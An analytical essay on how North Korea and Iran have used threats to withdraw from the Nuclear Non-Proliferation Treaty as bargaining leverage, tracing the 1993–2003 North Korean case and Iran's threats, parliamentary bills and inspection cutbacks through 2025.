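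In the meantime, the dispute escalated through steps largely unrelated to Article X. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon and mixed up the rods, so inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made. William Perry, then US defence secretary, later told PBS that reprocessing the fuel would have yielded enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. On 13 June North Korea left the IAEA, though not the NPT. Three days later the United States proposed UN sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war.

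American officials took the warning seriously. They had plans for an air strike on Yongbyon, though Gallucci recalled that the military options presented to President Clinton in June were for responding to a North Korean attack after a sanctions vote. According to PBS's *20 years later commemorating war averted*, a general told Clinton to keep two figures in mind, "one million killed and one trillion spent". While officials were meeting at the White House about the crisis, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with the outline of a freeze. The White House added the condition that the reactor not restart, and North Korea accepted.

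The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. Its main terms were:

- North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection, and eventually dismantle them.
- An American-led consortium would provide two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. The estimated cost was $4 billion, and South Korea was to bear more than half of it.
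- The consortium would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.
- The United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and both sides would ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations.
- North Korea would remain in the NPT, but would come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement only once a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

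The last term postponed the inspection of the two waste sites by at least five years. The demand for that inspection had prompted the notice, so the delay looks like North Korea's most direct gain from it. But the Americans conceded the delay in order to stop North Korea from separating more plutonium. Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, former US officials involved in the negotiations, write in *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis* that this was the American side's highest priority. Fischer likewise concluded that Washington could tolerate uncertainty about past plutonium, but would not accept further separation even if North Korea declared all the plutonium and put it under safeguards.

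The NPT would have allowed North Korea to separate plutonium on those terms. The United States was therefore seeking a restriction that membership did not require, and it must have offered most of the reactors and oil in exchange for that restriction. The risk of war helps explain why Washington preferred this exchange to bombing Yongbyon. The withdrawal notice had started the talks, and it still allowed North Korea to leave the treaty quickly if they failed.

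The timing of the 1993 notice also helped North Korea. The NPT's parties were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, and Wit and colleagues write that this made it more urgent to keep North Korea in. A state threatening to leave today has no such deadline to exploit, because the parties extended the treaty indefinitely at the 1995 conference.

North Korea was under pressure too, because the United States was reinforcing its troops in the South and China had hinted that it might not block sanctions. Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* points out that North Korea could have extracted plutonium from the fuel in its reactor at any time from 1992, and that it let the IAEA verify that it had not. This restraint gave Washington some reason to believe that North Korea would hold back if its demands were met.

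Critics in Congress called the deal blackmail, and others warned that it would encourage imitators. Gallucci answered that without the deal North Korea would have had more than 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. That figure is his rough estimate, but the freeze did stop plutonium production for eight years. The critics still had a point about incentives, because North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and received a better offer than states that kept theirs.

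### One day left

The framework broke down in late 2002. In October the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium halted oil shipments beginning in December. North Korea lifted the freeze, began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later.

On 10 January 2003, the North Korean government's *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the country's withdrawal. The government argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993, so only one day remained. It denied any intention of making nuclear weapons and offered to prove this to the United States if Washington dropped its "hostile policy". According to Nautilus Institute's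 *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003), North Korea also said that it might reverse its decision if oil shipments resumed, so it was still using withdrawal as a bargaining tool on the day it withdrew.

Lawyers and governments disagreed about whether the withdrawal was valid. Kirgis's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003) concluded that North Korea had broken the rule requiring three months' notice. But Kirgis read the rule as a promise that North Korea could break and still leave. On that reading, the withdrawal took effect either at once, with North Korea owing compensation to any state harmed by the short notice, or after three months. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that Japan considered North Korea still bound in April 2003 because North Korea had not followed the procedure. As recently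 as May 2026, Flatoff described the withdrawal as illegal.

Kirgis's reading seems stronger, since Article X leaves the decision to the departing state. The dispute lost most of its practical importance on 10 April 2003, three months after the announcement. It still matters for bargaining over a future notice, because the United States accepted a suspension in 1993 instead of insisting on cancellation, and this let North Korea argue that it could leave almost immediately.

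### The Council and the parties look away

The IAEA Board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003 by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. A week later, the Council referred it to a group of experts. One diplomat joked that the Council had "never seen a ball like this before" (*No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2003).

China blocked a critical statement on 8 April. The Council met in private the next day, and its president told reporters only that members had "expressed their concern". In *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, du Preez and Potter (2003) thought that North Korea's threat to treat sanctions as a declaration of war had probably influenced the outcome. The Council was also deeply divided over the invasion of Iraq, which had begun three weeks earlier.

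The treaty's parties met in Geneva later that month and could not agree on whether North Korea was still one of them. Russia, Britain and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records, also disagreed. Kucia reports in *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* that the chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, took custody of North Korea's nameplate so that the meeting could avoid the question. In the statement reproduced by UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, Molnár called this a temporary measure. The chair of the 2005 review conference did the same.

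The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) sets out the reasons for the evasion. If North Korea came back, it would be convenient never to have recognised its departure. If the parties did recognise it, they would have to either punish a state for using its right under Article X or do nothing, which would make it look acceptable to build up a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. They would also be admitting that a former member could become a new kind of nuclear-armed state.

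A drawback of leaving the question open was that North Korea could offer its return as a concession. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it promised to give up its weapons and rejoin the treaty. Thirteen months later it tested a nuclear bomb, and the Security Council, which had not punished the withdrawal itself, imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718.

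North Korea kept winning concessions after the test. In 2007 it closed its nuclear facilities and began dismantling them in return for fuel oil. It also recovered funds frozen at a bank in Macao, and in 2008 the United States removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. These gains count against Kwong's view that a state's leverage falls once it has left. But North Korea got them in exchange for action on its facilities, and it never rejoined the treaty. In May 2026 its UN envoy said it would not be bound by the NPT "under any circumstances whatsoever", according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). By then it had carried out six nuclear tests and was thought to have dozens of warheads.

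### How far Iran resembles North Korea

By 2005, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, Iranians negotiating with European governments had sometimes suggested that they would follow North Korea out of the treaty if pressed too hard. The argument for leaving has since become easier to make. North Korea has not been attacked since it left and built nuclear weapons, while Iran, which stayed in the treaty, has been the target of two bombing campaigns.

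Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, says North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after being caught cheating for the second time. *Iran and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Berendsen 2025), a paper by international officers at US Central Command, calls the use of withdrawal to extract concessions "the North Korean modus operandi". It also warns that Iran could stay in the treaty and use it as cover while secretly seeking help with a weapon.

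Iranian advocates of withdrawal give it too much credit for North Korea's safety. North Korea could threaten a catastrophe without nuclear weapons, because some of its forces were about 30 miles from Seoul and could shell the city. American intelligence also thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs in 1994. Iran's ability to fire missiles at Israel and at American bases did not prevent the attacks of June 2025 or February 2026. If Iran left the treaty without a bomb, it would have to rely on the same deterrent during the most dangerous period.

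North Korea also had the support of neighboring China, which supplied most of its fuel and food and shielded it in the Security Council in both 1993 and 2003. Russia and China have supported Iran diplomatically, but they could not stop the snapback of UN sanctions and did not stop the bombing. Withdrawal could even strain Iran's ties with Russia. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW in *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) that leaving the treaty could make cooperation at the Bushehr power plant much more difficult.

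Governments that wanted to punish an Iranian withdrawal would have more trade to disrupt than they had with North Korea. North Korea traded little with the outside world, so its survival depended mainly on whether China kept supplying it. Iran has a larger and more open economy that relies on oil exports, and it needs buyers, shippers and banks in several countries to keep taking the risk of dealing with it.

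North Korea and Iran differ most in how willing their enemies are to attack them. Wit and colleagues write that Washington would never have struck Yongbyon without first consulting South Korea, which would have suffered most of the retaliation. Israel and the United States have already attacked Iran twice. Iran also has no suspended notice to revive, so if it followed Article X it would have to give its enemies three months' warning.

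Iran has one asset comparable to North Korea's fuel rods of 1994, a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA estimates the stock at about 440 kilograms, and inspectors have been unable to verify where much of it is since the strikes of June 2025. Like North Korea between 1993 and 2002, Iran has stayed in the treaty while restricting inspections and holding material that other governments badly want under control. North Korea won a promise of two reactors and several years of oil shipments from that position, with its withdrawal notice suspended.

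## Iran's threats from 2018 to 2021

Iran used inspections as leverage long before 2018. In September 2005, soon after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president, the IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance and decided to refer it to the Security Council. Tehran replied that it might stop applying the Additional Protocol. On 20 November, the Majlis approved a bill requiring the government to do so if the referral went ahead. According to USIP, the bill did not affect ordinary inspections under the safeguards agreement. The Board reported Iran the following February, and Iran stopped applying the protocol. By then, Iranian negotiators had also hinted at leaving the NPT, but the Majlis had threatened only to end Iran's application of the protocol.

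### From the American exit to the first ultimatum

President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Iran first responded with complaints under the deal itself. Mohammad Javad Zarif, the foreign minister, later said he had sent three letters that year to Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief and coordinator of the deal's Joint Commission. He gave their dates as 10 May, 26 August and November, according to *Iran to Leave NPT in Case of EU Referral to Security Council* (2020), by the state news agency IRNA. In the last letter, he announced that Iran had started and finished the deal's dispute procedure and would begin to reduce its compliance.

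The letters mattered legally because the deal let a party stop performing its commitments over a complaint only after the dispute procedure had failed to resolve it. The E3 have always denied that Iran used this procedure in 2018, but Iran still insists that it did. In a letter the IAEA circulated in 2025, Iran quoted its own letter of August 2018 as saying that it had already "invoked the dispute resolution mechanism". The EU's diplomatic service recognises only two cases, both from 2020, in its *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)*. If Iran quoted its letter accurately, it had at least tried to open a case, and the E3's flat denial goes too far.

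Sources disagree about when Iran first added an exit threat to these complaints. *Iran's impending exit from the NPT* (Afrasiabi and Entessar, 2020) says that President Hassan Rouhani first raised it in a May 2018 letter to the other parties to the deal, and IRNA's report of Zarif's remarks gives the same date. But when a foreign ministry spokesman, Abbas Mousavi, explained those remarks the next day, he dated the letter to May 2019. The later date is more likely, because a statement by Iran's Supreme National Security Council on 8 May 2019, *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), referred to a letter that Rouhani had just sent to the leaders of Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia, and said that it described how Iran would react to a referral.

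Zarif had publicly raised the possibility of leaving the treaty ten days earlier, on 28 April 2019, after the United States tightened its sanctions on Iranian oil and gas. He called it one of Iran's many choices. He set no deadline and made no specific demand for other governments to meet.

The statement from Iran's security council was much more precise. Iran would immediately stop observing the deal's limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. The remaining parties had 60 days to meet their obligations, especially on banking and oil. If they failed, Iran would also stop observing the limits on enrichment and suspend the redesign of its heavy-water reactor at Arak. If they complied, Iran would resume whatever it had suspended. The council said it would give "a strong and immediate response" to a referral to the UN Security Council or to further sanctions, and left the details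 to Rouhani's letter.

Iran was therefore making two threats at once. It would abandon the limits in the 2015 deal step by step if it didn't get economic relief, and it might leave the NPT if the Europeans took its case to the Security Council. The exit threat was vaguer than the first, which had a timetable and reversible steps, and it depended on a referral that had not happened. Later that month Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, was similarly vague when Press TV asked how Iran would respond if the United States took the case to the Council. He mentioned leaving the deal and "other actions as to the NPT", and said senior officials would decide.

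Mojtaba Zolnour, who headed the parliament's nuclear committee, then confused the 60-day deadline with the threat to leave the NPT. On 17 June 2019 he said that little of the 60 days remained and that Iran would "suspend implementation" of the treaty afterwards, but Iran's security council had attached a different penalty to that deadline. Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's 300-kilogram limit on low-enriched uranium around 1 July. The 60 days ran out about a week later, and Iran stayed in the NPT.

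The episode supports the view that a deputy's threat is a poor guide to what the government will do. Zolnour's account of what Iran would do proved wrong within three weeks. In the six months after the council announced its plans, Iran largely carried them out.

In July, Zarif offered a concession, saying in New York that Iran was prepared to join the Additional Protocol formally if the United States lifted all its sanctions, according to *Iran Parliamentary Committee Ratifies Bill To Leave NPT Additional Protocol* (2020) by Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian broadcaster. Iran was already applying the protocol, so ratification would have made permanent the access inspectors already had. Washington did not lift the sanctions.

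### The E3 open a case

Iran reduced its compliance with the deal in five steps. It announced the fifth on 5 January 2020, two days after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran said its nuclear programme no longer faced "any operational restrictions", but it would continue cooperating with IAEA inspectors.

On 14 January the E3 referred Iran to the Joint Commission under the deal's dispute procedure. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) says that the three countries had warned Iran in December that they would do this unless it changed course. It says that their aim was to preserve the deal and that they were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure".

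Some people doubted that the E3 had acted freely. Davenport (2020) writes in *Europe Seeks to Avoid UN Iran Sanctions* that the Trump administration had reportedly threatened a tariff on European car parts if they did not start the procedure. The E3 said they had made the decision independently.

The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle the complaint, and foreign ministers had another 15. A three-member advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion, which the commission would have five days to consider. Any participant in the deal could then take the matter to the Security Council, but none had to. Without extensions, the E3 could have done so around 18 February, and the 30-day snapback period could have ended by about 19 March.

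The participants could, however, extend the first two stages by consensus. The immediate danger for Iran therefore came from the possibility that one of the E3 would refuse to agree to more time, not from the step they had already taken.

### What Zarif said on 20 January

Zarif responded on Monday 20 January, after a hearing in parliament. Much of the world's press reported him as saying that Iran would leave the NPT if the Europeans sent its case to the Security Council, but accounts of his words differ a good deal.

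USIP quotes Zarif as saying "we will withdraw from the NPT". IRNA's report that day opens with a similar promise but later says that a referral "may be followed by" a decision to leave. The Reuters story reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran Says It Will Quit Global Nuclear Treaty* (2020) likewise has a firm headline but a more tentative first sentence. Rappler, a Philippine news site, quotes a softer passage in which Zarif described what Rouhani's letter had said.

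Mousavi, the foreign ministry spokesman, then tried to clarify the position by referring back to the letter, which resulted in two more versions. One is in IRNA's *Spox comments on FM Zarif's statements on NPT exit* (2020). The other is in *JCPOA Parties Already Warned of Iran’s Plan for Possible NPT Exit* by Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards.

| Account | What would trigger the response | What Iran would do |
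|---|---|---|
| USIP, quoting Zarif | Further "improper behavior" by the Europeans, or a referral | "We will withdraw" |
| IRNA, 20 January, opening | Further "unjustifiable behavior", or a referral | Leave |
| IRNA, 20 January, later passage | A referral | Possibly decide to leave |
| Reuters, via Carnegie Endowment | A referral | "Will quit" in the headline, "could quit" in the text |
| Rappler, quoting Zarif on the letter | A referral | Discuss withdrawal, after considering other options |
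| IRNA, 22 January, on the letter | A referral and the return of the old sanctions | Leave |
| Tasnim, on the letter | A referral and the return of the old sanctions | Possibly leave |

The first difference is what Iran was committing itself to do. Anyone can check whether Iran keeps the promise "We will withdraw." If the E3 had referred the case and Iran had stayed in the treaty, Zarif would have been caught bluffing, and the risk of that embarrassment would have helped make the promise believable. Iran could have kept a promise to discuss withdrawal just by holding a meeting. The softer wording therefore gives the E3 much less reason to assign a high value to p1, the chance that Iran leaves if they press.

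The accounts also differ over what would prompt Iran to leave. A referral was a single act that the E3 controlled. "Improper behavior" could mean almost anything, and Tehran thought the Europeans had been behaving improperly since 2018. If that was enough to make Iran leave, the E3 had little to gain by holding back. The version with the strongest verb therefore gave the E3 the least assurance that restraint would keep Iran in the treaty.

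As Mousavi described the letter, Iran would leave the treaty once the old sanctions had returned, rather than when its case was referred to the Security Council. That would have given Iran at least another month to bargain after a referral. Iran would also not have had to leave if the Council settled the case in its favour.

Zarif may well have used both the hard and the soft wording that day, since he was both answering questions and describing a letter. The letter is the better guide to policy because the president signed it and the ministry relied on it. But the two Iranian agencies disagree about whether it says Iran "will" or "may" leave. A European official reading these statements in January 2020 could reasonably have concluded that a referral would make an Iranian exit more likely, and that Iran had left itself plenty of room to stay.

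### A motion and a conditional notice

On 28 January a group of deputies asked parliament to debate a motion to leave the NPT. Reuters' *Iran Lawmakers Call For Debate On Quitting Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2020) reported that they had gathered the minimum number of signatures and that the move was apparently meant to pressure the Europeans. Ahmad Amirabadi Farahani, a member of the Presiding Board, confirmed in Tasnim's *Iranian MPs to Discuss Motion on Quitting NPT* that the board had received the motion. The board had also received a motion to punish countries that helped enforce American sanctions.

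The motion never became law. Reuters noted at the time that deputies had sometimes withdrawn their signatures from earlier nuclear motions, which shows that signing could commit them to little. By June a newly elected Majlis had taken over, and its members focused on inspections instead.

Afrasiabi and Entessar, writing the same day, described a more ambitious idea that was circulating in Iran. The government would send the United Nations a *conditional* notice of withdrawal, saying that it would stay in the treaty only if the other parties to the 2015 deal kept their commitments. They thought that this would distinguish Iran from North Korea, because it would link withdrawal to a demand for fair treatment rather than to a weapons programme. (American prosecutors later charged Afrasiabi with acting as an unregistered agent of Iran. He denied the charge, and President Biden pardoned him in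 2023. His article is better evidence of what people in Tehran were discussing than of whether it was wise.)

A conditional notice of withdrawal has some appeal as a bargaining device, because other governments would have Iran's terms for staying in writing, which offers more assurance than a minister's remark. Article X, however, provides for notice from a state that has decided to leave. Other governments could have treated a conditional notice as invalid, and it would have been just another threat. If they had accepted it as valid, the three-month notice period would have begun, and Iran would have had to withdraw the notice or leave the treaty.

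Iran's demand for oil sales and access to banks was also hard to meet, because European governments could not force private companies to risk American penalties. Davenport reported that by March 2020 the trade channel the E3 had set up to get around the sanctions had yet to process a transaction. A conditional notice might therefore have committed Iran to leaving the treaty over something the Europeans could not deliver.

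Iran never sent one.

### A case left open for years

The E3 did not refer Iran to the Security Council in 2020. Four days after Zarif's remarks, the EU's new foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, extended the timetable. Borrell said in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (2020) that all the participants agreed the issues were complex enough to need more time.

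On 4 February, during a visit to Tehran, Borrell said that the E3 had agreed on "continuously postponing the dates and time limits" to avoid a referral (quoted in Davenport). *Europe to Avoid Taking Iran Nuclear Dispute to U.N* (Emmott, 2020) reported this as an indefinite extension. Borrell also asked Iran to keep the inspectors in place, which Emmott describes as his condition for any progress. Rouhani told him that Iran would return to its commitments when the other parties met theirs.

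This was close to what Iran had asked for, because the case stayed out of the Security Council, but it brought no economic relief. It is also hard to attribute to Zarif's warning, since the E3 had already said on 14 January that they wanted to save the deal, although Rouhani's letter had given them the same warning eight months before. Davenport suggested another possible motive, that the E3 were delaying until the American election in November because the Democratic candidates had all said they intended to rejoin the deal.

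The case then made little progress. The Joint Commission reviewed it in late February 2020 and referred it to experts, and in September it told the experts to continue. Iran filed its own case against the E3 on 3 July 2020, and Borrell extended that timetable too. The filing was hard to reconcile with Iran's claim that it had already exhausted the procedure in 2018.

From April 2021 to August 2022 the participants and the United States tried and failed to negotiate a revival of the whole deal. In September 2023 the E3 wrote that the dispute remained unresolved. They used this to justify keeping some of their sanctions beyond the date in October when the deal would have lifted them, and the EU did the same. This penalized Iran but did not involve the Security Council. The EEAS chronology, which runs from January 2020 to October 2023, lists no referral to the Council.

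### Washington tries snapback on its own

The United States wanted to trigger snapback before the UN arms embargo on Iran expired in October 2020, because snapback would have kept the embargo in force. On 20 August 2020, it notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments, which was meant to start the 30-day countdown to snapback.

Resolution 2231 gives participants in the deal the right to start snapback, but the United States had left the deal. American lawyers had been preparing an answer since at least the beginning of the year, when the State Department reportedly wrote a memo on the subject. They argued that the United States was still a participant for the purposes of the resolution because the Council had never amended the text to remove it.

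The argument had some basis, because a Security Council resolution and the agreement it endorses are separate documents. But to accept it, other governments would have had to agree that a state could abandon the deal, reimpose the sanctions the deal had lifted, and then use a remedy designed for those who had stayed. Months earlier, a European official had told Davenport that Trump "does not get to pick and choose the parts of the deal".

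Iran used American statements to argue that the United States had no standing under Resolution 2231. Its letter to the Security Council, published by Iran Watch, quoted John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time of the American withdrawal. Bolton had said that day that Washington was not using the resolution's provisions "because we're out of the deal". In August 2020, after leaving government, he wrote that those who said the United States had no standing were "right".

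The E3 all had seats on the Council that year, France and Britain as permanent members and Germany as an elected one. On 20 September, when the 30 days were up, the *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA* (FCDO, 2020) declared that the American notification was "incapable of having legal effect" and that any decision based on it would also have no effect. Borrell, who coordinated the deal, took the same position in *Iran/US* (2020), noting that the United States had taken part in none of the deal's activities since May 2018 and so could not start the process. Washington announced on 19 September that the sanctions were back, but the governments still in the deal did not act on the announcement.

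Press TV had asked Kamalvandi about this situation in May 2019, with the United States taking Iran's case to the Security Council. On a loose reading of Iran's warnings, the US move met the condition for leaving the treaty. Iran gave no notice of withdrawal, and its ministers do not seem to have renewed the January threat nearly as forcefully.

Iranian officials had a good reason to keep quiet about the withdrawal threat. Rouhani's letter, as Mousavi described it, made withdrawal depend on a referral and the return of the old sanctions. Iran argued that the American notification was void, so the sanctions had not returned. If Iran had announced that it was leaving because of snapback, it would have conceded that snapback had worked and punished the E3 for something they were resisting on its behalf.

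The episode is therefore a poor test of the threat. Iran stayed in the treaty, but both Iran and Europe held that its stated conditions for leaving had not been met. Unlike the United States, the E3 were undisputed participants, and their January complaint was still open. A notification from one of them would have been much harder to dismiss, but they did not send one until August 2025.

### The bill to end the Additional Protocol

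In June 2020 the IAEA Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate fully with inspectors. The American National Security Council complained the same month that no other country had ever denied a formal request for access under the Additional Protocol. On 23 June the national security committee of the Majlis, which had taken office that spring, approved a motion to make the government stop applying the protocol. The committee invited Zarif and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the atomic energy organisation, to discuss the motion at its next meeting, planned for 6 July.

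A broader bill, titled "Strategic Action to Lift Sanctions", followed in early November. Its sponsor was Zolnour, the deputy who had said in June 2019 that Iran would suspend the NPT and who now chaired the national security committee.

On 27 November an attack near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. The Majlis met two days later, and 232 of the 246 deputies present backed the bill, but reports disagree about what they approved. Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* says both that they passed a "double-urgency motion" and that they ratified the bill. Iran International's *Iran Parliament Threatens Nuclear Escalation After Assassination Of Official* explains more clearly that the vote was to give the bill double urgency and that deputies still had to approve its contents.

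At the beginning of December the chamber accepted the bill's outlines and then its clauses, and the Guardian Council let it become law. The figure of 232 is therefore the number of deputies who wanted to speed up the bill, though few of them can have been unsure what was in it. The killing better explains why the bill moved quickly than why it existed, since Zolnour had submitted the text weeks earlier and the committee had approved the central idea in June.

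According to the clauses listed by Tasnim and in World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment*, the bill ordered the atomic energy organisation to:

- produce at least 120 kilograms of uranium a year enriched to 20 per cent at Fordow, an underground site, starting within two months. The 2015 deal had allowed enrichment only to 3.67 per cent;
- raise its monthly output of enriched uranium (the two reports disagree about whether 500 kilograms was the new total or the size of the increase);
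- install at least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced type, at Natanz within three months;
- run at least 164 of the still more advanced IR-6 machines at Fordow and increase them to 1,000 by 20 March 2021;
- restore the Arak reactor to its design from before the deal, within four months.

The inspection clauses first required the government to end the access that inspectors had under the 2015 deal beyond what the protocol provided. If Iran's banking relations with Europe and its oil sales there had not returned to normal by a deadline, the government then had to stop applying the protocol as well. The deadline was three months according to World Nuclear News, but two months according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

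Neither stage touched the safeguards agreement, and none of the reported clauses provided for withdrawal from the NPT. Some coverage suggests otherwise. Zolnour told Tasnim that the bill combined "suggestions about Iran's withdrawal" from the treaty with measures on the nuclear deal, and Crisis Group describes it as requiring the government to "suspend NPT implementation". Zolnour may have been referring to earlier drafts that the bill had absorbed. The bill the deputies passed resembles the 2005 bill, which also called for Iran to stop applying the protocol in response to an unwelcome decision abroad and left ordinary inspections in place.

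Dropping the protocol rather than leaving the NPT made sense for a parliament that wanted leverage. Iran could drop the protocol without breaking the treaty or giving notice, and could resume it just as easily. Leaving the treaty was riskier. That decision also belonged to the Supreme Leader, so a parliament that valued its standing with him had reason not to push for it.

The vote shows what deputies were willing to enact two days after a killing that some of them blamed partly on the IAEA. Hossein Salimi, a spokesman for the presiding board, said after a closed session that parliament suspected inspectors of involvement. If the Majlis was ever going to push for withdrawal on its own initiative, that week would have been a natural time. But the deputies did not vote on an exit bill, so the vote doesn't show that one would have failed.

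### The government objects, then complies

Rouhani opposed the bill, saying that his government did "not agree with that resolution" and considered it harmful to diplomacy. He also argued that Iran's enrichment was already stronger than ever, implying that parliament did not need to order more. Joe Biden's recent victory in the American election helps explain his timing. On 21 December, ministers from the remaining parties to the deal acknowledged the prospect of an American return and said that they would respond positively.

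Speaker Mohammad-Bagher Ghalibaf told deputies that eagerness to negotiate made Iran look weak and that the bill would show the country's enemies they had miscalculated.

Unlike Zarif's statements, the law bound the government, because it set dates and made refusing to carry it out a crime. Foreign governments could no longer hope that Rouhani would quietly let the deadline pass, as Iran had let Zolnour's pass in 2019. His public objections may have made the threat more believable, because they suggested that he would have to carry it out despite opposing it.

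The law offered less assurance that Iran would reverse its steps. Iran International reported that Iran would do so if European trade resumed. But according to World Nuclear News, the law only required the government to send parliament a proposal for "reciprocal action" if the other parties returned to their commitments. If that is right, a government that got the relief it wanted would still have needed the consent of deputies who distrusted the negotiation.

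The other parties did not restore Iran's trade in time. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal, but it still allowed the inspections required by its safeguards agreement. This considerably weakened monitoring. A year earlier, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said that as long as Iran applied the protocol, the world would "always have prompt warning" of anything worrying.

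Talks on reviving the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021. In March 2022 Borrell said that a final text was essentially ready, but the governments never agreed on it, and Iran has not resumed applying the protocol.

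## Iran's threats from 2024 to the end of 2025

In 2020 Iran could argue that its conditions for leaving the NPT had not been met, but that was much harder to argue in 2025. Iranian diplomats warned the E3 that Iran might leave if UN sanctions returned. The sanctions returned on 28 September, but Iran sent no notice of withdrawal. The bombing of its nuclear sites in June and a critical IAEA resolution in November also prompted talk in the Majlis of leaving the treaty. Each time, the government reduced its cooperation with inspectors but stayed in the treaty.

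| Event in 2025 | Who linked it to leaving | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli and American strikes, 13–24 June | Deputies, once the bombing had begun | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |
| Return of UN sanctions, 28 September | Two deputy foreign ministers, beforehand, and many deputies | Said it would suspend a new inspection arrangement |
| IAEA Board resolution, 20 November | A member of the Majlis national security committee, after the vote | Formally cancelled that arrangement |

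Only the warnings about sanctions were exit threats in the strict sense, because officials made them in advance and the E3 could respond by holding off on sanctions. After the strikes and the November resolution, deputies proposed leaving the treaty as a reprisal for what had already happened.

### Talk of a bomb in autumn 2024

On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, which retaliated on 26 October. Between the two attacks, members of the Majlis wrote to the Supreme National Security Council asking it to revise Iran's defence doctrine to permit nuclear weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Iranians Debate Whether It's Time to Develop Nuclear Weapons*. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* puts their number at 39 of 290. The members had no power over doctrine and set no ultimatum. But Iran could not lawfully build a bomb while in the NPT, so anyone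 who took their request seriously also had to consider withdrawal.

Aladdin Boroujerdi, a member of the Majlis national security committee, openly called withdrawal "a serious idea" and said parliament would have to approve it.

Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was more cautious. When Iranian journalists asked him that autumn about leaving the treaty, he said parliament would have to decide first, and its decision would take effect only once the Guardian Council had approved it as law. Even then, he said, there would be "a 90-day window for negotiations" with the IAEA.

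Eslami was slightly wrong about the law, because Article X does not oblige anyone to negotiate during the three-month notice period. But he plausibly described how Iran might use that time. The Stimson Center reported that some American experts worried Iran might give notice before the next American president took office and bargain while the period ran.

Eslami's caution was part of a wider change. In April 2024, the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for defending Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked the sites. Several other officials and deputies gave similar warnings that spring. By October such statements had become rare, although the danger of an attack had probably grown. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* infers that Tehran had come to see the threats as an invitation to attack. Nobody outside the leadership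 can confirm this, but Eslami's answer supports it, because he offered reassurance when he could easily have made a threat.

### Snapback becomes the condition

In November 2024 the IAEA Board passed another resolution against Iran and asked for a full assessment of its past and present nuclear activities. Iran announced that it would start up additional advanced centrifuges. The assessment could give the E3 grounds for snapback, which they had until 18 October 2025 to trigger.

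Iranian and European diplomats met in Geneva soon afterwards. On 3 December Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for the Majlis national security committee, told reporters what Majid Takht-Ravanchi, a deputy foreign minister, had said about the talks. Iran International's *Iran threatens to withdraw from NPT if sanctions snap back* (2024) gives the statement as "one of the options we proposed was withdrawing from the NPT" if snapback happened. *Tehran to abandon NPT over snapback enforcement* (Seif Qazi, 2024), citing the state agency IRNA, gives it as "leaving the NPT is one of our options". Both headlines make withdrawal sound much more definite than the quotations do, as did the headlines about Zarif's remarks in January 2020.

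Takht-Ravanchi's warning deserved more attention than the deputies' letter because it named an event that the E3 controlled. However, as a deputy foreign minister he carried out policy and did not set it, and the public heard his words second-hand. His warning also did not cover what Iran would do if the E3 let the October deadline pass.

### The noncompliance finding

On 12 June 2025, while Iran and the United States were negotiating a new agreement, the IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 members abstained (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*).

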